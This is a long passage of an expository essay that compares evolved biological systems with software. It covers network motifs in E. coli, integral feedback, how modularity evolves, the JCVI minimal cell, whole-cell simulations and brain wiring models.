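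In both software and biology, whether a change counts as "neutral" depends on the test. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs. For each program, they held back a test that the bug made it fail, then made 5,000 altered versions that passed the remaining tests. In eight of the programs, at least one altered version also passed the held-back test. Those versions had seemed equivalent to the original until the researchers tried a new input, just as many yeast strains seem normal until the growth medium changes.

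### How programs lose their design

Even a carefully designed program can lose its design as people change it. Suppose a routine for printing invoices happens to leave the customer's address in memory. Another programmer, in a hurry, reads the address from there to print delivery labels. A few years later a third programmer tidies up the invoice routine, and the labels come out blank. Nobody designed the connection between invoices and labels, and no document mentions it. After enough changes like this, the documents no longer match the program, and many of the people who knew how it actually worked have left. People on internet forums call programs that grow this way "spaghetti towers".

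One of the computer scientist Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution is that a program in use becomes more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. The usual remedy is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Evolution has no real equivalent, because selection cannot favour a rearrangement for the sake of changes that might come later.

The Linux kernel shows how far a successful program can drift from a clear plan. Its MAINTAINERS file lists who looks after which code. Eichinger (2021), in *So you're a Linux kernel developer?*, tried to identify the kernel's subsystems but found no clear list. The file had more than 100 sections with "media" in their names, but none for the media subsystem itself. Eichinger had to infer the subsystems by drawing a graph that linked sections with files in common, much as Jonas and Kording's algorithm inferred groups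 of transistors from their wiring. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that the full graph was rather messy. The graphics code appeared as small overlapping clusters, which did not fit the hierarchy that the kernel is supposed to have. But the graph shows how people divide maintenance work, and the running code may have cleaner boundaries.

Large systems do not always decay, either. Villegas and colleagues followed Debian through 14 major releases. The average number of other packages that a package depended on rose from 1.5 to nearly five, and the share of packages that no other package used fell from its early level of about 80 per cent. Over the last six releases, though, modularity (Q) rose from 0.5 to about 0.7. The researchers also measured the average share of packages that would stop working if one were removed at random. This share fell over the releases, although Debian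 grew so fast that a smaller share could still mean more packages. Modularity began to improve at about the time when Debian introduced a more modular installer and its developers became more professional, but Villegas and colleagues could not trace the improvement to any single change.

AI systems that write code may change the balance between adding code and tidying it. In *The Messiest Codebase in the Universe (so far)* (2026), Petrucco, a biologist, describes a program that coding agents wrote from scratch to manage a company's operations. It had reached about 500,000 lines. Petrucco could not read the programming language and judged the work only by what the program did. Duplicated code kept appearing, and old modules remained after people had begun to forget what they were for. The agents almost never refactored, though they were instructed to keep the code tidy and could recognise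 many of the problems when asked.

Petrucco nevertheless found that adding features and fixing old ones became easier. The essay suggests that the messiness of the code might be helping. If two features each have their own copy of a routine, an agent can change one without breaking the other, much as a spare copy of a gene can take on a new function. On this view, making code easier to read can make it harder to change, because reuse shortens a program but makes its parts depend on each other.

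This is one practitioner's impression of one project, and Petrucco says it is not a scientific finding. The work may have become easier because the agents improved or because the people learned how to instruct them. Duplication also makes bugs harder to fix, since a bug in a routine with six copies needs six repairs, and the copies may have diverged by the time anyone looks for them. Still, the project is useful for the comparison with cells because its code could survive without anyone understanding it, as long as someone checked that the program worked, and the result had duplicates and leftovers like those in a genome.

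### Counting an organism in bits

One argument for optimism about biology is that organisms are smaller than large programs when both are measured in bytes. DNA has four letters, so each carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or a quarter of a byte. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters and the human genome about 3.1 billion, of which roughly 1.5 per cent directly encodes proteins. Linux had over 12 million lines of code in 2010, according to Zimmer. The calculation below assumes 30 characters per line and one byte per character.

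| | Calculation | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| ***E. coli* genome** | 4.6 million × 2 bits | 1.15 |
| **Protein-coding part of the human genome** | 46.5 million × 2 bits | 11.6 |
| **Linux source code, 2010** | 12 million × 30 × 8 bits | 360 |
| **Whole human genome** | 3.1 billion × 2 bits | 775 |

By this count, the bacterium is about 300 times smaller than Linux. Most changes to the assumptions would not alter that ranking. Source code is repetitive, but even if compression reduced it to a fifth of its size, Linux would still take up 72 megabytes. The comparison with humans is much less clear, because the human genome is about six times smaller than the compressed Linux or eleven times larger, depending on how much of the genome one counts. Much of the DNA that encodes no protein helps to control genes, and biologists disagree about how much of the rest does anything. Genome size is a poor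 guide here because, among the more complex cells that Villegas and colleagues examined, the amount of DNA grew roughly as the square of the number of genes.

More seriously, length does not measure difficulty. Comments and descriptive names add bytes to a program but make it easier to understand. Removing them from Linux would make it "simpler" by this measure but much harder to maintain. In Thompson's evolved circuit, the 32 cells that mattered took only 576 bits at 18 bits per cell. That is 72 bytes, about the length of a short sentence, yet the investigators still could not fully explain them.

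The missing information was in the physics of the chip, and a genome relies on physics even more heavily. A gene specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, but how the protein folds and what it binds to depend on forces that the DNA does not describe. The genome also needs a working cell to read it. Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, treats the genome as a program and the rest of the cell as the machine that runs it, and points out that "computers do not make computers". A cell has to use its existing machine to copy its program and build another machine. Counting the letters of its DNA leaves out that machine. The count for Linux also leaves out the processor, but engineers have a manual for it.

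### Design and access

Programmers have two advantages over biologists, which comparisons between cells and software usually treat as one. First, somebody designed the program, so there may be a specification, meaningful names and a person to ask. Second, programmers can copy the program, log what it does, return it to an earlier state and run it again exactly. The second advantage comes from the computer and has little to do with the program's design.

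Access to software can make up for a good deal of disorder in it. Suppose that Linux begins to fail and nobody knows why. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* covers 810 versions of the kernel, released over 14 years. If the oldest of them works and the newest fails, a programmer can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from working to failing, and so on. Ten tests are enough to find where the failure began, because ten halvings can search up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. The programmer does not need to understand the kernel, and the method works however badly the kernel's modules overlap. It does require every old version and a failure that recurs reliably.

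Biologists rarely have a full record of how a system evolved or a way to restore its exact state. Villegas and colleagues studied the Debian operating system partly because the evolutionary path of gene networks is so poorly known. Some laboratories freeze samples of evolving bacteria and later revive them, but this restores a strain's genes and not the exact state of any one cell. Two cells with the same DNA contain different numbers of many molecules and may respond differently to the same drug. A programmer, by contrast, can save a program's entire memory and reload it bit for bit.

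Design and access also come apart in practice.

| | Easy to copy, log and rerun | Hard to copy, log and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | a program under test | a server that failed once and left no log |
| **Not designed** | a sorting routine after 250 random changes | a cell in a patient |

A server's programmers may know exactly what it was meant to do and still never find a fault in it, because some bugs depend on the precise timing of several processors and disappear when logging slows one of them down. Other software is easy to observe even though nobody planned it. Schulte and colleagues made random changes to a sorting routine, kept the versions that still passed its tests, and repeated this until they had versions 250 changes away from the original. Anyone could run one of these versions a step at a time and watch each number move. They are also easier to understand than a cell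 because they are tiny, began as a designed program, and are known to sort.

Better instruments can gradually improve biologists' access to cells, but complete access to the 6502 was not enough for Jonas and Kording to explain how it worked. Cells have no written specification for instruments to reveal, so biologists have to find another way to know what to look for.

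## The case that evolved systems are intelligible

Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, thinks biologists can learn what to look for in a cell. Cells have to keep working despite noise, damage and changing surroundings. Alon argues that few designs can do this, that evolution keeps arriving at the same ones, and that people can recognise them. His textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* describes many of them.

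The book changed the mind of John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. In *Book Review*, he recalls a talk by a synthetic biologist who had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer and asked an engineer what it did. The engineer refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans." The biologist thought all of biology was like this, and Wentworth used to agree.

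### Wiring patterns that recur in E. coli

Alon's evidence begins with a map of gene regulation in *E. coli*. The map has 424 nodes, each a gene or a group of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into RNA together. Its 519 links run from genes for transcription factors to the genes they control. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes. Alon searched the map for network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur far more often than expected by chance.

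One way to find out what chance would give is to keep the same numbers of nodes and links and reconnect the links at random. Each link then has a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to its own starting point, as a set of lecture notes, *Lecture 17*, explains. The expected number of self-regulating genes is therefore

519 / 424 ≈ 1.2,

with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The real network has 40.

A feed-forward loop has three genes, X, Y and Z. X regulates Y, and both X and Y regulate Z. There are about 424³ ways to choose three nodes in order, and each of the three links exists with probability 519/424², so the expected number of loops is

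424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8.

Alon gives 1.7, plus or minus 1.3, and counts 42 in the real network.

This comparison exaggerates the excess because it spreads the links evenly, whereas in the real bacterium a few regulators control many genes. If X has 100 targets and Y has 50, chance gives them about 12 targets in common, and a single link from X to Y then completes 12 loops. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) therefore uses random networks in which every node keeps its real number of incoming and outgoing links. It reports 40 loops in the bacterium, against 7 ± 3 in the random networks. The excess falls from about twenty-five times to about six times, but it is still around ten standard deviations, which answers the objection fairly well.

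Milo and colleagues also found more feed-forward loops than expected by chance in yeast's gene network, in the nervous system of a small worm and in some electronic chips. The worm's excess was modest, at 125 loops against an expected 90, but one chip with 10,383 nodes had 424 loops where chance would give about two. Food webs showed no excess. Evolution and engineers therefore seem to arrive at the same pattern when a network has to process information. But a motif helps an investigator only if somebody has also worked out what it does. Jonas and Kording could not have learned from a count of loops that the 6502 contains an adder.

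### How a feed-forward loop ignores a brief signal

Suppose that X and Y both activate Z, and that the cell makes Z only when both are present. A signal switches X on at once, but Y has to build up first. Let Y reach half of its maximum in 30 minutes, so that after *t* minutes it stands at

1 − 2^(−t/30)

of the maximum, and suppose Z needs Y to be at half.

| Length of signal | Y when the signal ends | Time spent making Z |
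|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21% | none |
| 25 minutes | 44% | none |
| 40 minutes | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 75% | 30 minutes |

When the signal stops, X switches off and the cell stops making Z immediately, however much Y remains. The loop therefore delays the start of the response but not the end, and signals shorter than half an hour have no effect on Z.

*E. coli* has a loop of this kind for the sugar arabinose. X is activated by a molecule called cAMP, which becomes more abundant when glucose runs out. Alon's laboratory added cAMP to living bacteria and found that the arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, which have no such loop. When the researchers removed the cAMP, the arabinose genes switched off with no extra delay. When the bacteria move between growth conditions, stray pulses of cAMP last about as long as the delay in switching on,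 so the loop probably keeps the bacteria from responding to these pulses by making unneeded enzymes.

Self-regulation has a use too. Most proteins in a growing bacterium disappear mainly because growth dilutes them, so a protein that the cell makes at a constant rate takes one generation to reach half its final level. A gene that represses itself can start by producing fast enough for five times the level needed and shut down when there is enough. It reaches half the needed level in about 0.15 of a generation, since

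5 × (1 − 2^(−0.15)) ≈ 0.5.

Researchers who built such a circuit in *E. coli* measured a response about five times faster than that of an ordinary gene.

However, motifs with the same wiring can behave differently. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the same three arrows have the opposite effect. The cell starts making Z at once and continues after X has gone, until Y runs down. *E. coli* controls some of the genes for its flagella, the filaments it swims with, in roughly this way. It keeps making their products for about an hour after the signal stops, and deleting the gene for Y abolishes the delay. A wiring diagram would show the same loop for flagella as for arabinose. A biologist who recognises the motif knows which measurement to make next, but still has to find out how Z combines its two inputs, and biologists have done this for relatively few genes.

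A motif might also behave differently once it is connected to others, but the motifs that control spore formation in *Bacillus subtilis* can still be understood one at a time. When this bacterium starves, it turns into a spore and switches on hundreds of genes in three waves, controlled by four linked feed-forward loops. In two of the loops, a regulator X activates a gene Z but also activates Y, which represses Z, so production of Z rises and then falls as Y builds up. The other two loops add delays. Analyzing each loop separately and combining the results correctly predicts a pulse of gene activity, a later pulse and then a last group of genes that stays on. It is less clear whether this would work in the denser networks of animals.

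### Why integral feedback returns to its baseline

*E. coli* finds food through a behaviour called chemotaxis. It swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the concentration of food rises, the bacterium tumbles less and so keeps going the right way. If the concentration then stays at the new level, tumbling returns to exactly its earlier rate, so the bacterium can detect the next rise.

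Integral feedback can produce an exact return. Let u be the outside signal, y the cell's response and z a quantity that acts as a memory:

y = a·u − b·z

dz/dt = k(y − y₀).

The memory z grows whenever the response y is above its baseline y₀ and shrinks whenever it is below. The system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires y = y₀ because k is not zero. The settled response therefore does not depend on the values of a, b, k or u.

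If a, b and y₀ all equal 1 and u is 5, z settles at 4 and y at 1. If u then jumps to 8, y jumps to 4, but z climbs to 7 and brings y back to 1. If a were 2, z would climb to 15 instead, and y would still end at 1. Changing k alters only how long this takes. Ordinary feedback, in which the correction depends on the present response, doesn't bring y all the way back. With y = u − 4y, for example, y is 1 when u is 5 and 1.6 when u is 8. That correction lasts only while some error remains, whereas z keeps its value after the error has gone.

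The derivation holds only if the system settles instead of oscillating, z can rise far enough, and the memory, z, does not decay. If z decays at a hundredth of the rate k, y in the example ends at about 1.07. This matters in growing cells because growth dilutes their contents. The equations also include no mechanism that protects y₀ itself.

Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler predicted that the exact return in *E. coli* came from the architecture of its network and did not depend on precise reaction rates, as *Vertex results for the robust analysis of uncertain biochemical systems* recounts. Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, then tested the prediction in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. The normal rate of tumbling and the time the bacteria took to adapt both changed, but the bacteria still returned precisely to their starting rate, as predicted.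 Biologists could therefore explain the exact return while knowing few of the rate constants, which makes it a good example of what Green means by a design principle.

The same principle seems to operate on a much larger scale in the control of blood sugar. In Wentworth's account of Alon's book, the memory is the number of beta cells, the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. They slowly multiply while glucose is above about 5 millimolar and slowly die off while it is below, and insulin makes the rest of the body take up more glucose. A mutant beta cell that overestimated glucose would multiply and take over. As a defence, beta cells die when they sense very high glucose, as such a mutant would. But if glucose really is very high, healthy cells die too, insulin falls and glucose rises further. Alon connects this runaway loop with type 2 diabetes. The disease has other causes too, but here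 understanding the design suggests where to look for a fault, which biologists seemed unable to do with Lazebnik's radio.

Some designs look wasteful until one knows what they achieve. Certain receptors both activate and deactivate the same signalling molecule. If there are R receptors, which activate at rate k₁ and deactivate at rate k₂, the active share p settles where

R·k₁(1 − p) = R·k₂p, so p = k₁/(k₁ + k₂).

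R cancels, so a cell that happens to have 20 per cent more receptors than its neighbour reads the same signal.

It is harder to establish how few designs work than how well one of them works. The best evidence in *Book Review* that few designs work concerns the chemical gradients that lay out an embryo's body. Researchers used a computer to search plausible mechanisms for one that would place a boundary correctly even if the source made too much or too little of the chemical. Only a few small regions of the search space worked, and all of them used much the same mechanism. This is compatible with nearly half a million of Prinz and colleagues' lobster circuits passing their test, because those circuits shared one wiring plan and differed in strengths. Even if few mechanisms work, each can work with a great many settings.

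### Feedback in amplifiers and in genes

Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, takes up Lazebnik's comparison with the radio and looks at one of its parts, the amplifier. In the 1920s, telephone companies needed amplifiers for long-distance calls, but the vacuum tubes in them varied so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, thought of subtracting a fraction β of the output from the input. If the amplifier alone multiplies its input by A, the whole circuit multiplies it by

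A / (1 + Aβ),

which is close to 1/β when A is large. With A = 100,000 and β = 0.1, the result is 9.999. If A falls by half, it is 9.998. The circuit now depends on β instead, but two resistors set β, and manufacturers could make resistors far more consistently than tubes.

A gene that represses itself obeys nearly the same equations. In Khammash's model, a 1 per cent rise in the production rate raises the protein's level by about 0.22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the gene does not repress itself. But self-repression also makes the level sensitive to how steeply repression sets in, and a 1 per cent change in that steepness raises the level by about 2 per cent. Production rates vary a lot between cells, but the steepness should hardly vary, because it depends on how many copies of the protein join together before they bind to the DNA. Both circuits are therefore sensitive mainly to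 things that usually don't change.

Feedback can't protect a system from every disturbance. Engineers know this limit well, and *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* (2025) examines it in biochemical systems. Feedback that suppresses slow disturbances tends to amplify some faster ones. When researchers repeatedly raised and lowered the salt or sugar concentration around yeast, growth almost broke down at one frequency, although yeast copes well with a steady increase. Such weak points are useful to investigators because a disturbance that cells seldom meet in nature may expose a mechanism that normal conditions hide.

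Robustness can also help biologists choose between mechanisms that fit the same data. In a simple model of tissue renewal, the daughter of a stem cell either remains a stem cell or becomes a mature cell. According to Khammash, stronger feedback in this model only makes the tissue less vulnerable to one kind of disturbance by making it more vulnerable to another. Adding a third possible fate, such as dying or becoming a different type of cell, makes the tissue far more robust, which led researchers to reconsider whether the two-fate model was plausible. This inference assumes that the more robust design is the one that evolved, so it can suggest a mechanism but can't confirm it.

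Khammash accepts that robustness makes parameters hard to infer. If a protein's level barely responds to its production rate, measuring the level reveals little about the rate. Alon's intelligible designs are therefore compatible with the sloppy models of Gutenkunst and colleagues, and feedback may be one reason for both.

### How evolution can produce modules

Simon's watchmaker parable gives a reason to expect evolved systems to be nearly decomposable, but computer simulations of evolution usually produce tangled ones. In *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), Wentworth describes how Nadav Kashtan and Alon explained the difference in 2005. In one of their tasks, a network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. Networks evolved toward that one goal did not become modular. When Kashtan and Alon switched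 the goal every 20 generations, for example from "both sides" to "either side", the networks developed separate modules and reached good performance much faster.

Both goals have the same two subgoals, recognising a pattern on the left and recognising one on the right. When the goal switches, a network that handles the subgoals separately has to rewire only the last step, while a tangled network has to change in many places. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

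Real environments may not change in this way. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) tested the idea and found that bacteria from more variable environments tended to have more modular metabolism. But Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that nobody knows how many environments keep the same subproblems while recombining them, or whether they change often enough to matter. They tested a cause that neuroscientists had already suggested, the burden of building and maintaining connections, which could produce modularity even if the goal never changes. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a longer one delays the signal.

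Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the same eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations. In half of the trials, they selected only for performance. In the other half, they also selected for shorter connections, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Modularity (Q)** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules** | 0% | 56% |
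| **Generations to adapt from "both" to "either"** | 65 | 3 |
| **Generations to adapt from "either" to "both"** | 222.5 | 12 |

Perfect solutions exist both with and without modules, so selecting for performance alone does not favor modules. The solutions with the shortest wiring are modular. Networks evolved with a penalty on connections also performed slightly better, probably because they were smaller and had fewer values for evolution to adjust. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, later found that the same penalty leads to networks with modules arranged in a hierarchy, the structure Simon described.

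The evidence that evolution economises on connections is strongest for brains and blood vessels. For genes it is mostly a plausible guess, based for example on the limited space for binding sites next to a gene. If the guess is right, it may help to explain why the bacterium's network looked tidier than Linux, since a programmer can call an existing routine with almost no effort. It would also make Thompson's circuit a poor guide to cells, because that circuit evolved toward one fixed goal with no penalty for extra connections, and these simulations produce tangled networks under those conditions.

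Other simulations show that the result depends on details. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Wagner obtained modules without switching between goals. They required one set of genes to produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones, as an embryo's cells must when they specialise. But in the gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating between targets did not produce modules under any of the settings tested. The way mutations work may also matter, as Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues explored in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013). Mutations that multiply a link's strength leave weak links weak, while mutations that add a random amount keep restoring links that selection had nearly removed.

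Evolution can therefore produce modules, but it need not do so everywhere. Wentworth gives the ribosome as a counterexample. Its task hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. The neutral ratchet that Lukeš and colleagues describe would explain this lack of modularity equally well. Wentworth says he has seen no quantitative evidence that changing goals are a realistic model of natural evolution.

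### Wentworth's conclusion and its critics

Wentworth concludes from Alon's examples that the need to work robustly "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures", and that something can look like noise merely because nobody understands it yet. But textbooks contain the mechanisms that biologists have managed to explain, so Alon's chapters would look much the same if nine-tenths of the cell were impossible to understand. Wentworth has replied that an unexplained mechanism is not necessarily opaque, and that some mechanisms will remain unexplained until biology is finished. That is true, but it doesn't show what proportion of mechanisms can be understood. A fairer test would be to choose circuits at random and count how many of them biologists could explain.

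The map of *E. coli* may have a similar bias, because biologists find simple connections more easily than complicated ones. Alon's group checked that the motifs were still far more common than expected by chance after it removed or rearranged a quarter of the links at random. This test addresses random mistakes in the map, but not a tendency to miss one kind of link.

Motifs might also become common without being selected for their function. Suppose gene X activates gene Y, and Y also represses itself. If a mutation duplicates Y, the copy keeps the DNA sites where X and Y bind, so X now regulates both genes and the original Y regulates the copy. These three genes form a feed-forward loop, which can appear this way even if it isn't useful. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* (Camas and Poyatos, 2008) discusses the dispute between adaptive and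 neutral accounts, and reports that a regulator's tendency to form these loops depends on how many genes it controls.

Similar genes in different organisms often have feed-forward loops, in which a gene X regulates a gene Y and both regulate a gene Z. The regulators in these loops often belong to unrelated protein families, so the organisms cannot simply have inherited the loops from a common ancestor, though new loops could still have formed repeatedly by chance. Two of the eight possible combinations of activation and repression also account for 80 per cent of the loops in *E. coli*. In both, X activates Y and Z. About 58 per cent of the network's links are activating, so if the signs were independent, we would expect X to activate both in only 0.58² ≈ 34 per cent of loops. But only ten different genes act as X in these loops, and one regulator that activates most of its targets could account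 for many of them.

A third reply is that useless links should not last. According to *Lecture 17*, a single *E. coli* cell dividing every 20 minutes has about 10¹¹ descendants after 12 hours, of which about 100 carry a copying error at any given letter of DNA. The lecture concludes that self-regulation would disappear within days if it were useless. That doesn't follow, because a mutation must spread after it arises, and 100 cells in 10¹¹ are still very few. A better estimate is that harmless mutations replace the original at the rate at which they arise. If an error in any of ten letters destroys a link, a useless link has a one in 100 million chance of being lost per generation, so at 20 minutes per generation it would last about 4,000 years on average. Wild bacteria divide more slowly, but even a hundred times as long is short in evolutionary terms. The corrected argument is reasonable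 evidence that selection maintains many of the 40 self-regulating genes, unless new links of this kind form as fast as old ones disappear.

The neutral account of feed-forward loops has not been ruled out, but it concerns why the loops are so common more than whether people can understand them. Whether selection favoured the delay or the loop arose by accident, the arabinose genes respond after 20 minutes, and a biologist can predict that delay from the wiring and a few measurements.

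## Simulating, simplifying and predicting cells

The arabinose loop in *E. coli* has only three parts, but the bacterium has more than 4,000 genes, and studying them one circuit at a time is slow. Researchers have tried to speed this up by building a cell with as few genes as possible, simulating a whole cell on a computer, and training neural networks to predict the effects of genetic changes without first having to explain them.

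### Building a minimal cell

*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to make a cell so simple that biologists could learn what every gene in it does. The team, at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California, started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite whose ancestors got nutrients from their animal hosts and so had already lost many genes. The researchers could write a genome on a computer, synthesise it, assemble it in yeast and transplant it into a cell of a related species, which then lost its own genome. Their starting version of the genome had 901 genes.

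To design the first reduced genome, the researchers combined published knowledge with data from cells in which a piece of DNA had landed in a gene at random and disrupted it. They removed 440 genes that seemed dispensable. To make faults easier to find, they divided the genome into eight segments and tested each reduced segment with the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one of the eight gave living cells, and these grew poorly.

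The early data had shown which disruptions a cell could survive, but not how well the survivors grew. The researchers therefore disrupted genes at random again, listed the disrupted genes in the surviving colonies, let the cells compete for more than 40 generations, and listed them again. They called a gene "quasi-essential" if it appeared mainly on the first list, which meant that cells could live without it but grew more slowly. Of the 901 genes, 240 were essential, 229 were quasi-essential, and 432 seemed dispensable.

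The second design kept the quasi-essential genes. Each of its eight segments worked when combined with the other seven-eighths of the original genome, but a genome made of all eight new segments did not produce a living cell. The biggest difficulty was synthetic lethal pairs, which are pairs of genes where a cell can survive losing either one but not both. When the two genes were in different segments, each segment could pass its test because the original genome supplied the other gene, but the combined genome lacked both. The researchers mixed new and original segments to find combinations that lived, looked for genes that had become necessary in them, and identified 26 candidates to put back. Two more rounds of design led to JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes and a smaller genome than any natural cell known to reproduce on its own.

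This was close to debugging software. The researchers kept a working version, swapped in one eighth of the new design at a time, and confirmed each repair by checking whether the cell lived. The method required little knowledge of what the genes did, and it worked on an evolved organism with overlapping parts because the team could build and test almost any version. The final genome has 111 genes that the first design left out and lacks 100 that the first design kept, mostly because the early disruption data were poor.

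The result is one of several possible minimal cells. It doubles every three hours, compared with one hour for the starting version, and needs a medium that supplies nearly all the small molecules it uses. In an abstract for JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* (2026), Ali Navid describes computer studies where the order in which a cell loses genes determines which remaining genes become indispensable.

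### The genes without an explanation

Hutchison and colleagues could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes. They recognised the general type of 84 of these. For example, they could tell that a gene encodes a protein that carries something across the membrane, but not what it carries. They could not reliably assign even a general type to the other 65.

Ten years later, about 15 per cent of the cell's proteins remain unexplained, according to Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They took 56 proteins that had no informative description and compared their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins. This gave clues to the functions of 16 and left 40 without a predicted function. The clues still need experimental tests. More than 56 genes probably lack a precise explanation,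 because the 56 exclude proteins whose general type biologists already knew.

One of the 16 shows why a small genome can still be puzzling. Bacteria often carry a gene for a toxin next to a gene for an antitoxin that keeps it in check, so a cell that loses the antitoxin may die. JCVI-syn3.0 makes a protein that resembles an antitoxin, but the researchers had already deleted the matching toxin. The antitoxin should therefore be useless, yet cells grow worse when its gene is disrupted. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that the protein may have a second job. Disrupting the gene may also disturb a neighbouring one. Nearly every deletion in a minimal cell has a visible effect, so it avoids the problem of silent knockouts seen in yeast, but the effect shows only that the gene matters, not what it does.

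Cell division has been similarly hard to explain. JCVI-syn3.0 grows into filaments and irregular bubbles. JCVI later identified seven genes that restore normal division, five of which had unknown roles. A version called JCVI-syn3A includes these genes and usually divides into round cells. But at the 2026 workshop, Alejandro Serrano Sánchez and colleagues reported that when they deleted *ftsZ*, one of the two genes already known for their role in division, most JCVI-syn3A cells stayed round. The gene may therefore not be essential for division in this cell, even though that is its textbook function.

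JCVI's researchers can replace and rearrange parts. In one test, they grouped the genes in an eighth of the genome by process, much as a programmer tidies code, and the cells grew about as fast as before. The researchers still cannot state the procedure that keeps the cell alive. Emily Hagens of Stanford wrote in another workshop abstract that biologists do not understand all the essential functions of any natural cell.

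### Simulating a whole cell

A whole-cell model is a computer program that tracks a cell's molecules as the cell grows. An early system, E-CELL, calculated how concentrations would change given the chemical reactions a user entered. *On an algorithmic definition for the components of the minimal cell* gives two reasons why modelling a complete cell is difficult. Biologists do not know all the interactions, and no single computational method seems to suit all the known ones. Equations for smooth change work well for a sugar with many thousands of molecules, but a cell may have only one copy of a gene, and chance affects when the cell next copies it into RNA.

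In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues combined different methods in a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 500 genes. The model works roughly as follows:

1. The program starts with the number of each kind of molecule in a newborn cell.
2. Separate models of processes such as metabolism, DNA copying and protein production each calculate what changes over a short step of time.
3. The program adds these changes to a shared record of the cell's contents.
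4. It repeats the calculation until the cell divides.

This procedure assumes that the processes barely affect one another within a single step, which is Simon's short-run independence. The assumption worked well enough for the model to predict some effects of deleting genes, as *Ten future challenges for synthetic biology* describes.

The newest simulations of the minimal cell also track the positions of the cell's contents. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated a complete cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A, including metabolism, chromosome copying and separation, growth and division. According to Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the average length of the simulated cycle over repeated runs was within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced measured RNA lifetimes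 and numbers of ribosomes. Simulating a 105-minute cycle took six days, about 80 times as long as the cell needs, even though the researchers ran DNA copying on a separate graphics processor.

Not all of this impressive agreement is prediction, because Thornburg and colleagues used images of real cells to constrain growth and repeatedly refined the simulation after comparing it with experiments. As with sloppy models, a good match to normal growth does not show that every rate is right. In a workshop abstract, Marina de la Fuente García and colleagues note that metabolic models of the minimal cell have left out allosteric regulation, in which a molecule speeds up or slows down an enzyme by binding away from its working site. Their model of the cell's metabolism jumped sharply between three states as the glucose outside the cell changed, but the transitions became gentler when they added this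 regulation to two enzymes. A simulation could therefore reproduce the normal cycle and still respond wrongly to a change of food.

Measurements of the minimal cell have revealed other gaps in the simulation. Enguang Fu and colleagues found that removing genes had unexpectedly changed the activity of some of the remaining genes, because the deleted DNA included sites where the cell starts copying neighbouring genes into RNA. They are now revising the simulation to track each copying enzyme as it moves along the genome.

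A simulation also cannot include a function that nobody knows about. The program can simulate making a protein of unknown function and subtract the materials used, but it has no rule for what the protein does. Deleting an essential gene that encodes such a protein might make the simulated cell grow slightly faster, because it saves those materials, but would kill the real cell.

Zaida Luthey-Schulten, who leads the Illinois group, told Quanta Magazine (2022) that one simulation, using an earlier version of the model, could recover results that would otherwise take many experiments. Researchers understand the cell in the sense that they can predict its behaviour, within the conditions they have checked. They also have much of the access that programmers have, since they can stop the simulation, inspect any molecule and run it again from the same state. The simulation explains more than the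 transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 did, because its rules already describe ribosomes and enzymes by what they do. But researchers had to discover those rules first, and they still have to experiment on the simulation to find out which rules matter for a particular behaviour.

### What wiring diagrams of brains have predicted

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Researchers have since mapped the central brain of the fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Such a map shows which parts can affect each other directly, as the 6502's wiring list does, but unlike that list, it does not include enough about the parts to simulate the system without further assumptions.

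*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* tests how much a model built on simple assumptions can predict. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the accumulated charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted signalling chemical determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. When the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that the fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

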